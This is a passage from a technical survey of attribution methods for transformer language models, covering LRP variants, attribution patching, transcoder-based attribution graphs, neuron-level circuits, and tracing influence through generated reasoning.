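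| Step | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $(x-\mu)/[\sigma]$ | The same |
| Non-linear function $g(z)$ | $z\,[g(z)/z]$ | The same |
| Attention weight times value | $[a]\,v$ | $\tfrac12av+[\tfrac12av]$ |
| Softmax | Receives no relevance | Unchanged |
| Query times key | Receives no relevance | $\tfrac12qk+[\tfrac12qk]$ |

AttnLRP splits a product into two halves that add up to the correct value, but only one half has a gradient, so each factor gets half of the relevance. The softmax needs no change because its rule is already the same as Gradient×Input.

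Ali and colleagues introduced this trick for attention and normalisation. Arras and colleagues proved that it reproduces the rules for all the layers and extended it to AttnLRP. The trick avoids dividing by small numbers, so it doesn't need $\epsilon$. It also ran faster than LXT, the library Achtibat and colleagues released, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 on Llama-3.2-1B and 1.8 to 2.0 on BERT.

The table also shows that, with the brackets in place, CP-LRP explains the same linear network as DecompX, with the same frozen weights and the same straight line through zero for each neuron. A linear network gives the same answer whichever end the calculation starts from, so the two methods should give the words identical scores, apart from differences in how they treat learned constants. DecompX computes the scores for all classes at once, while CP-LRP needs one backward pass for each target but uses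 much less memory.

### The order of multiplication

Sundararajan and colleagues had shown with their two small networks that LRP can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that AttnLRP's rule for products has this problem too. Consider $2\times3\times4=24$. A program can multiply the first two numbers first, or the last two:

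| Calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2\times3)\times4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $2\times(3\times4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first row, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, then splits the product's 12 equally between the 2 and the 3. Moving the brackets to group the 3 with the 4 gives 12 to the 2 and 6 each to the 3 and the 4, although the function is the same.

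Leave-one-out avoids this because setting any of the numbers to zero removes the whole 24. However, its scores add up to 72, so they don't divide up the output. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero and Shapley values both give 8 to each number, wherever the brackets are, and these scores add up to 24. The problem therefore comes from splitting products two at a time, not from conservation itself.

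You et al. then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using attention without a softmax. Without the softmax, a program can multiply the queries and keys first or the keys and values first, and get the same output. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither version's scores agreed with leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing an input (the correlations were 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method can be consistent across implementations and still disagree with leave-one-out.

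The problem is less serious in an ordinary transformer, where the softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so users of the same model will get the same scores. But the example shows that the proportions are a convention. A value gets half of the relevance and a query gets at most a quarter because of where they enter the calculation, regardless of how much they matter to the answer. CP-LRP's rule of giving all the relevance to the value is also a convention.

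### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You et al. compared the two methods on BERT models trained to classify film reviews, using short texts from SST and longer ones from IMDB. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also ran deletion tests. In the table, "after deletion" is the average output after removing the highest-ranked tokens first, so lower is better. "Gap" is the difference between this and the output after removing the lowest-ranked tokens first, so higher is better.

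| Method | SST: correlation | SST: after deletion | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: after deletion | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.26 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.25 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 2.70 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

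CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but the two methods were practically equal on IMDB. In deletion tests, AttnLRP did better on SST and CP-LRP did slightly better on IMDB, although You et al. describe AttnLRP as the stronger method in these tests.

Leave-one-out, in the last row, predicts single deletions perfectly by definition, yet its ranking did worse than both forms of LRP when many tokens were deleted. On IMDB, its gap was less than half of theirs. Leave-one-out underrates words that repeat each other, and long reviews often repeat the same opinion. A high correlation with leave-one-out therefore shows that a method predicts the effect of removing one word, but doesn't show that it is more faithful in general.

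To find out where the difference arises, You and colleagues started with AttnLRP and switched individual layers to CP-LRP's rule. On SST, the middle and late layers mattered most. Switching the first six of the twelve layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.29, while switching the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for switching all of them. The tenth layer gave the largest single-layer gain.

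On IMDB, by contrast, switching the first seven, eight or nine layers gave the best correlation, 0.30, while switching only the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. Switching the ninth layer alone helped more than switching any other single layer. The results for both datasets therefore suggest that switching some of the middle layers helps, but only the SST results are evidence against using AttnLRP's rule in the late layers.

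You et al. argue that the softmax rule causes two kinds of error. When attention is spread evenly, the weights may reflect the head's default behaviour rather than the text, but the rule still sends relevance through them. The rule also relies on a first-order approximation, so it can miss the large change caused by removing a token entirely. The experiment can't separate these errors from the effect of the equal split, because switching a layer to CP-LRP removes both the softmax rule and the equal split.

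### Relevance for positions

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that LRP should also assign relevance to information about word order. Where a model adds a position vector $P_i$ to each word embedding $E_i$, their method divides the relevance of each entry in proportion:

$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{P_i+E_i+\epsilon}\,R(E_i+P_i)$$

If the word contributes 0.3 to an entry and the position contributes 0.1, the entry's relevance of 2 is split into 1.5 for the word and 0.5 for the position. A method that reports only the word's part doesn't account for the full output.

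Llama and many other recent models use rotary encodings instead. Every layer rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between two tokens reflects the distance between them. The rotation is a multiplication by a matrix, so Bakish and colleagues apply AttnLRP's equal split and assign half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the matrix. They collect this relevance separately for every layer, and a token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of the relevance for its word and its positions. The rules for rotary encodings conserve relevance, but the published scores don't add up to the output because they leave out the negative parts.

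Each ranking was scored on how well it picked out tokens that preserve the model's output. With Llama-2-7B, trained to classify film reviews, adding positional relevance to AttnLRP raised the score from 0.779 to 0.796. With Llama-3-8B, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-token prediction. These gains are small, but more surprisingly, positional relevance alone scored 0.771, 0.374 and 0.557 in the same three tests, close to AttnLRP each time and higher on the multiple-choice questions.

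Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign that position carries much of the signal. For the models with rotary encodings, a simpler explanation is that the rule gives a rotation a fixed half of the relevance of the query and key it acts on, so a token gets high positional relevance whenever its query or key matters, even if its exact place in the text doesn't. The tests mask tokens without moving them, so they can't distinguish the two explanations.

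### Rules for operations instead of layers

Most LRP software has rules for whole layers and needs new code for each new type of model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which instead has rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. It follows the record that training software keeps of every operation in the forward pass.

That record is designed for gradients and leaves out some numbers that LRP needs. The gradient of $c=a+b$ is 1 for both inputs, so the software doesn't store $a$ and $b$, but LRP has to know them to divide the relevance of $c$. DynamicLRP handles this with what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise:

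1. It postpones the division and continues down the network until it finds stored values.
2. It recalculates $a$ and $b$ from those values.
3. It divides the relevance and passes the shares down the path it has already covered.

DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 models, including Llama, the speech model Whisper, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Coverage means only that a rule exists for a step. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the inputs in proportion to their absolute values. If $a=5$ and $b=-3$, and their sum has a relevance of 2, this rule gives them 1.25 and 0.75, while the epsilon rule would give 5 and −3. Both rules conserve relevance, but the absolute-value rule gives $b$ positive relevance even though it lowered the sum. Every residual connection is an addition, so the choice of rule could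 affect the scores considerably.

On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's score in a deletion test. It processed 9.7 images per second, compared with AttnLRP's 6.0, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.96. For that test, Lee and Millan Arias sent relevance through only the last multiplication in each attention block and skipped the softmax. Although DynamicLRP is general software, its users therefore still have to decide how to treat attention.

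In the language tests, RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large had to mark an answer within a passage. The token with the highest relevance lay inside the marked answer 97% to 99% of the time. This test is fairly easy. A model that marks the answer's first word computes the score from the vector at that word, so much of the relevance would stay there even if the method traced the context badly.

### Sending the output direction backward

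Layer-wise Target Propagation, the method that Jantsch and colleagues timed against DePass, sends back a direction instead of a relevance for each unit. It starts with $u_w$, the column of the output matrix for the chosen token, which is the direction in which the normalised final vector must move to raise that token's logit. At each layer, the method works out which direction in the layer's input would have the same effect. The residual connection passes the direction down unchanged, and each block adds a correction. When the direction $t_i^0$ reaches the embeddings, a token's score is

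$$A_i=x_i^0\cdot t_i^0$$

The correction from an attention head has three parts. If $t_i$ is the direction at position $i$, the value path sends back

$$\sum_i a_{ij}\,W_VW_O\,t_i$$

to position $j$, which is what any method with frozen attention would do. The query and key paths use a number for each pair of positions,

$$\delta_{ij}=a_{ij}\left(v_j-\sum_m a_{im}v_m\right)\cdot W_Ot_i$$

$\delta_{ij}$ is positive if the value at $j$ raises the target more than the head's average does, so more attention to $j$ would increase the target. The query path multiplies $\delta_{ij}$ by the key at $j$ to find how the query should change, and the key path multiplies it by the query at $i$ to find how the key should change.

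Recent models such as Llama use a gated feed-forward block, in which each neuron multiplies a content signal $c$ by a gate $g(s)$. The corrections for the two signals are

$$\text{content: } g(s)\,(w_D\cdot t)\,w_U,\qquad \text{gate: } \frac{g(s)}{s}\,c\,(w_D\cdot t)\,w_G$$

where $w_U$ and $w_G$ are the weights that produce $c$ and $s$, and $w_D$ is the vector that the neuron writes to the stream. The content correction freezes the gate, and the gate correction replaces its curve with a straight line through zero. The standard deviations in normalisation stay constant throughout.

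Jantsch and colleagues multiply each path by an adjustable weight. The default weights are one half for the value path, a quarter each for the query and key paths, and one half for each of the two feed-forward paths. AttnLRP's equal splits produce the same proportions, and the softmax step also follows AttnLRP, so with the default weights the two methods should give nearly the same scores on a Llama-style model. Jantsch and colleagues leave AttnLRP out of their main comparisons, so their results are better read as further evidence about AttnLRP's rules than as evidence for a different way of dividing credit.

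The method also inherits AttnLRP's loss of relevance. The softmax steps lost about 2.3% in each layer, and at the input, the sum of the scores differed from the logit by an average of 73% of the logit's size. This error is smaller than the 101% for Gradient×Input, but still too large to treat the scores as a complete breakdown of the logit.

Because the direction is available at every layer, the same kind of product also scores heads and neurons. To check these scores, Jantsch and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual heads and measured the effect on 200 prompts that required Llama-3.1-8B to choose between two names. Across all 1,024 heads, the scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.80. The rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of the heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

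Results with the adjustable weights also help in choosing between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. On factual prompts, AttnLRP's proportions were among the settings that ranked input tokens best. They did better than putting all the weight on content, which freezes attention as CP-LRP does but also freezes the feed-forward gates. On SST, You and colleagues found that freezing attention worked better, but they tested an encoder without gates and measured agreement with leave-one-out. Neither rule is likely to be best for every model. In Arras and colleagues' subject-verb tests, AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2.

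## Attribution graphs of internal components and features

Scores for input words can show that "key" led a model to predict "is" after "the key to the cabinets", but they don't show which attention heads and feed-forward blocks carried the information that "key" is singular to the end of the phrase. Other methods score these internal components, and attribution graphs also show how each component affects later ones.

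### Scoring components one at a time

The simplest method, direct logit attribution, uses the exact split of the final vector into the outputs of the heads and feed-forward blocks. With the last standard deviation held constant, head $h$ in layer $l$ adds

$$D_{l,h}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{head}_{l,h}(n)\cdot\left(u_{\text{is}}-u_{\text{are}}\right)$$

to the logit difference, where $u_w$ is the output matrix's column for token $w$, with the rest of the normalisation folded in. One forward pass gives this number for every component.

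Direct logit attribution misses effects that pass through later layers. A head that copies the grammatical number of "key" to the position of "to" scores zero, even if a later head copies that information to "cabinets" and the model's answer depends on it.

Activation patching catches such effects. It runs the model on a second prompt $x'$, such as "the keys to the cabinets", saves the output of one component $n$, and inserts it into a run on the original prompt $x$:

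$$c(n)=F\left(x\mid n\leftarrow n(x')\right)-F(x)$$

All later layers respond to the inserted vector, so the score includes indirect effects. But each component needs its own run, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and about 459,000 feed-forward neurons at every position.

Attribution patching estimates all the scores at once by multiplying each component's change by its gradient:

$$\hat c(n)=\left(n(x')-n(x)\right)\cdot\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial n}$$

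Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but its estimate can be poor when the model is far from linear. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with the coefficient used in relevance propagation. In practice, this coefficient is the gradient computed while holding constant the standard deviations used in normalization and the curved part of each non-linear function.

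The simplified normalisation from the last section, which divides a vector by its length, shows why freezing the length can help. It turns $(3,4)$ into $(0.6,0.8)$. Replacing the vector with $(-4,3)$ would change the first output from 0.6 to −0.8, a drop of 1.4. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 0.8. Freezing the length gives the correct 1.4, because both vectors have length 5. Two similar prompts probably give vectors of similar length at the same position, so the frozen version should often be closer to the true change.

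Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must choose between two names, like the earlier watermelon prompt. The table gives each estimate's correlation with activation patching for four of their eight models, attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
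| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP was better in every case except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. Its correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it may work less well on larger models. The experiment used ordinary gradients for attention, so these scores include a component's effect on where later heads attend.

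### Replacing the feed-forward blocks

Unlike component scores, the graphs in Information Flow Routes show which components feed into which others. But a node for a whole feed-forward block doesn't show what the block computed. Single neurons seemed no better as nodes, since many respond to several unrelated things.

In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, instead built graphs from transcoders, trained substitutes for feed-forward blocks that express each block's output through a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

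$$a^l=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l\right),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{l'\le l}W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}a^{l'}$$

Here $x^l$ is the stream that the block reads, $a^l$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat y^l$ is the estimate of the block's output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the error in $\hat y^l$ plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token on average. The largest for a smaller 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average.

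A model that runs on these substitutes is not accurate enough to stand in for the original. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model's top prediction stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence.)

Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention weights and standard deviations at their original values, and add an error node for every layer and position to supply the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's estimate. The replacement model reproduces the original output exactly because the error nodes correct every transcoder error, so the match doesn't show that the features reflect how the model computes its answer.

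### Edges, paths and pruning

The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens' embeddings, the error nodes and the output logits. With everything else frozen, the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{l_s\le l<l_t}\left(d_s^{\,l}\right)^{\top}J_l\,e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\,l}$ is the vector it writes in layer $l$, and $e_t$ is the vector that $t$ uses to read the stream. The matrix $J_l$ adds up every way of getting from one to the other through the residual stream and the frozen heads. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks, because other features already represent them. An edge is therefore a direct effect, and indirect effects appear as paths of several edges.

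Suppose a "singular noun" feature at "key" has an activation of 4, and a head at "cabinets" gives "key" an attention weight of 0.5. Once the head has copied the feature's vector, its product with the reading vector of a later "singular subject" feature is 0.6. The edge between the two features is

$$4\times0.5\times0.6=1.2$$

Suppose the later feature also receives 0.5 from an error node and −0.2 from the embedding of "cabinets". Its total input is then 1.5. We assume this is above the feature's threshold, so its activation is also 1.5. If each unit of activation adds 2 to the logit of "is", the edge to the logit is 3. Of this, 2.4 comes through the "singular noun" feature, 1.0 from the error node and −0.4 from "cabinets".

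Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node to sum to one, and add up the strength of all paths. If $\hat A$ is the rescaled table of edges, the total influence of each node on each other node is

$$B=\hat A+\hat A^2+\hat A^3+\cdots=(I-\hat A)^{-1}-I$$

In the example, the "singular noun" feature supplies 1.2 of the later feature's 1.9 input, or 63%. If the later feature supplies half of the logit's input, the path has a strength of 0.32. Pruning then keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%.

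Cross-layer features shorten the paths in attribution graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer, and the average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthening each other. If the original model works this way, the shorter graph hides part of its mechanism.

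### Testing a graph by intervention

The local replacement model may work differently from the original, so a graph is only a hypothesis about the original. Ameisen and colleagues test this hypothesis by changing features in the original model. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph showed paths from each of the last three words to features that promote the matching letter. Reversing the sign of the "Digital" or "Analytics" features weakened a group of features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph.

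In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59. The attribution graph had separate paths for the sum's last digit and its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected if both numbers ended in 6.

The influence between pairs of features, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. The local replacement model predicted the direction of a change fairly well one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8), but its errors grew considerably over further layers.

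The case studies are a lenient test of the graphs in two ways. In the acronym case, the researchers chose the range of layers in which suppressing a group had the largest effect on the output. They also kept attention weights fixed during the interventions, so the tests could not reveal effects that the graphs miss because of frozen attention.

### What the graphs leave out

The largest omission in attribution graphs is why an attention head attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show that the model selected it because it had followed "Aunt". When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter "B" in the list of options but didn't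 show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes many graphs essentially useless.

They suggest attributing the match scores to pairs of features, one at the position doing the attending and one at the position it attends to. If we ignore normalisation and learned constants, and write each stream vector as a sum of parts $a_sd_s$, the score is

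$$q_i\cdot k_j=\sum_s\sum_t a_sa_t\left(d_sW_Q\right)\cdot\left(d_tW_K\right)$$

where $s$ runs over the parts at position $i$ and $t$ over those at $j$. One pair might combine "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". With 200 parts at each position, a single match score has 40,000 pairs. The sum also explains only the score. The attention weight depends on the scores of all the other positions too, and the model may spread one behaviour over several heads. AttnLRP and the method of Jantsch and colleagues do send credit to queries and keys, but they score each side separately and don't show which pairs matched.

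Error nodes are the second gap, since nothing in the graph explains them. The largest transcoders left a reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These errors add up along a path. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, error nodes supplied about 20% of the input to the important nodes, but 39% of the influence on the output started at an error node. With ordinary transcoders, the figures were 22% and 63%. Paths of two and four steps would give roughly these results, since the share of influence that avoids error nodes would be $0.80^2=0.64$ and $0.78^4=0.37$. The error share can be much higher on unusual text. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, error nodes took up almost the whole graph at the scrambled words, and the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to those words.

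The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the name of a well-known person suppresses "can't answer" features. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find these features.

### Neurons as nodes

The model's own neurons reproduce every feed-forward block exactly, so a graph built from them needs no error nodes or extra training. Earlier evidence, however, favoured learned features, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned parts. On a verb-number task with the small model Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 of these features accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

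Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons treated the wrong units as neurons. Those comparisons used the entries of the block's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the actual neurons. Using the activations inside the block instead made the selected sets about 100 times smaller on Llama 3.1 8B.

The study scored a set of neurons $C$ by replacing all other neurons' activations with their averages and measuring how much of the logit difference $m$ survived:

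$$\text{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron averaged. With RelP choosing the neurons, about 200 brought the score close to one on phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The attention heads kept running, so this doesn't mean that 200 neurons do the task alone.

Arora and colleagues then drew edges between neurons, using RelP with frozen attention. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, but no change to the "state" group altered its top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed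 the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

Two studies from November 2026 add support for using neurons as the unit of analysis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and their outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention John, but its output is easy to name. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, similarly found that neurons can have short descriptions and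 predictable activations.

For graphs, this suggests labelling a neuron by what it writes in the specific case being studied. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains that a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. The outgoing half of the edge formula therefore carries over directly. The incoming half is harder because a neuron in a gated block multiplies two readings of the stream, and dividing the credit between them needs a convention such as RelP's equal split. Transcoder features avoid this problem because each reads the stream with one vector, so its incoming edges add up exactly.

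Neuron graphs may also be hard to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A graph for one output needs only the neurons that affect it, yet Arora and colleagues found their graphs too large for a person to interpret easily. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders gave better graphs than neurons, but they chose neurons by activation strength alone, which doesn't measure influence on the output. Neurons therefore seem better for measuring effects without an unexplained remainder, while cross-layer features still offer shorter graphs, but neither solves the problem of frozen attention.

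### Predicting errors from the graph

Two studies tested whether an attribution graph's overall properties reveal that a model is making a mistake. Both built their graphs from ordinary transcoders, using the public library *circuit-tracer*.

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, first released in October 2025, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built an attribution graph for each step as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved logic and arithmetic problems. They trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from numbers summarising each graph's size, feature strength and connections, and the model's confidence. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to each line of Python, Java and C++ that Gemma-2-2B wrote.

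The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong item above a random correct one. Chance is 50%. The last column shows how many correct items the graph classifier also flags when it catches 95% of the errors.

| Items | Graph classifier | Best baseline | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: true/false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Steps: arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
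| Steps: word problems (GSM8K) | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |
| Lines: Python | 79.9% | 51.4% | 78% |
| Lines: Java | 68.1% | 57.5% | 80% |
| Lines: C++ | 72.2% | 59.1% | 81% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but too little to build a reliable checker. Only 0.2% of steps in the logic problems were wrong, so a checker that caught 95% of the wrong steps would produce about 400 false alarms for each real error.

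The reasoning study's baselines included classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors, which scored only 53% to 56%. *CodeCircuit* compared its trained classifier only with untrained measures, such as the model's confidence, so part of the classifier's lead may come from the training itself.

Its labels are a more serious concern. GPT-4o judged each line and was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong. A correct line that follows a mistake therefore counts as an error, and later lines are more likely to be labeled wrong. Graphs also tend to grow as the text gets longer, so the classifier could partly be detecting how far into the program a line is. This would also help explain why its AUROC rose from about 80% to nearly 92% as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He and colleagues did not include a baseline using only the line number, which would test this.

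The signs of error also depend on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on word problems, below the best untrained baseline, and one trained on word problems did worse than chance on logic. Transfer between programming languages was slightly better, at 53% to 62%. In the two studies' two-dimensional plots of the graph summaries, wrong reasoning steps lay within the wider spread of correct ones, but the pattern was reversed for lines of code, although He and colleagues call the results consistent.

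The shape of the graph also mattered less than the studies' titles suggest. When Zhao and colleagues removed the measures of how nodes connect, the arithmetic score fell only from 92.5% to 90.9%. Removing feature strength lowered it to 88.3%.

Both studies also used graphs to correct a model's error. When evaluating `(7*((5+9)+7))`, Llama 3.1 correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The graph showed a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. Setting that feature to zero led the model to add 7 first and reach the correct answer, 147. In *CodeCircuit*, Gemma-2-2B wrote a binary search with the line `high = mid`, which can make the program loop forever. Suppressing one feature, which He and colleagues interpret as a "greedy matching" habit, changed the line to the correct `high = mid - 1`.

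These repairs show that the chosen features could affect the mistakes. But they are individual cases, so they don't show how often the method would find the right feature or whether suppressing a different one would have worked as well.

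## Following influence through generated text and reasoning

Because a decoder reads its own output, information travels forward through the text as well as up through the layers. A prompt word can therefore affect an answer even if the model doesn't reread that word when writing the answer. This indirect influence matters most for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

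Suppose a prompt has three sentences:

- P1: "Ana buys 3 boxes of 4 pens."
- P2: "She loses 5 pens."
- P3: "She sells the rest for 2 dollars each."

Asked how much Ana earns, the model writes three steps:

- G1: "3 × 4 = 12."
- G2: "12 − 5 = 7."
- G3: "7 × 2 = 14."

To write the last step, the model needs only the 7 from G2 and the price from P3. Direct attributions for the three steps might look like this:

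| Step explained | P1 | P2 | P3 | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| G2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | – |
| G3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

The bottom row gives 70% of the credit to the model's own reasoning and none to P1 or P2. That may accurately describe what the model read at the last step, but the answer still depends on how many boxes Ana bought. If she had bought 4, the answer would have been 22.

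Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this effect in Qwen3-8B, using AttnLRP on questions that required finding several facts in a long text. The input received 19% of the credit when the model answered directly, but only 7% when it reasoned first. The share of the relevant input tokens that AttnLRP ranked in its top 10% also fell, from 26% to 9%.

### Adding up every route through the text

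Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that fills in the missing routes. It takes any existing attribution method and applies it to every generated token or sentence, scoring both the prompt and the text generated so far. If $T_{ij}$ is the score of unit $j$ for generated unit $i$, CAGE removes the negative scores and makes each row sum to one:

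$$A_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,T_{ij})}{\sum_m\max(0,T_{im})}$$

It then multiplies the scores along each route and adds up the routes:

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Ameisen and colleagues use the same sum to prune their graphs, but their nodes are features inside the model, while CAGE's are pieces of text. In the example, the final step now gives

$$\begin{aligned}\text{P1:}\quad&0.7\times0.6\times1=0.42\\ \text{P2:}\quad&0.7\times0.4=0.28\\ \text{P3:}\quad&0.3\end{aligned}$$

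P1 had no credit before and now has the most.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only the direct prompt scores. They tested five base methods, including Integrated Gradients and ReAGent, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters. They used two datasets: MorehopQA, whose questions require several facts and some reasoning, and Facts, in which the model must repeat some of the facts in its prompt. CAGE did better in all 40 deletion tests, with an average gain of 11%. These tests are far from independent, since they combine five methods, two models, two datasets and two ways of scoring the same deletions. Some gains were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185 (lower is better), and the largest was 30%.

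On school mathematics problems, with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, CAGE again won all 40 deletion tests, by 16% on average. Walker and Ewetz also inserted irrelevant sentences into these problems and checked whether each original sentence received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE won 17 of these 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. Nearly all of the gain came from two base methods that remove or replace sentences. With Integrated Gradients, the average gain was about 4%. This check measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a model need not rely equally on every sentence in a problem.

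CAGE requires the base method to explain the whole response, one unit at a time. This can mean thousands of attributions, which take much more compute than the final sum.

### Explaining a long span at once

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, reduces this cost by explaining many tokens together. It builds on ALTI and Information Flow Routes, which measure how close each copied vector lies to the vector it feeds. For a span $S$, FlashTrace adds up the vectors at all its positions and measures closeness to the total. An attention head's contribution from token $j$ to the span is then

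$$\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,a_{ij}\,v_jW_O=\left(\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,a_{ij}\right)v_jW_O$$

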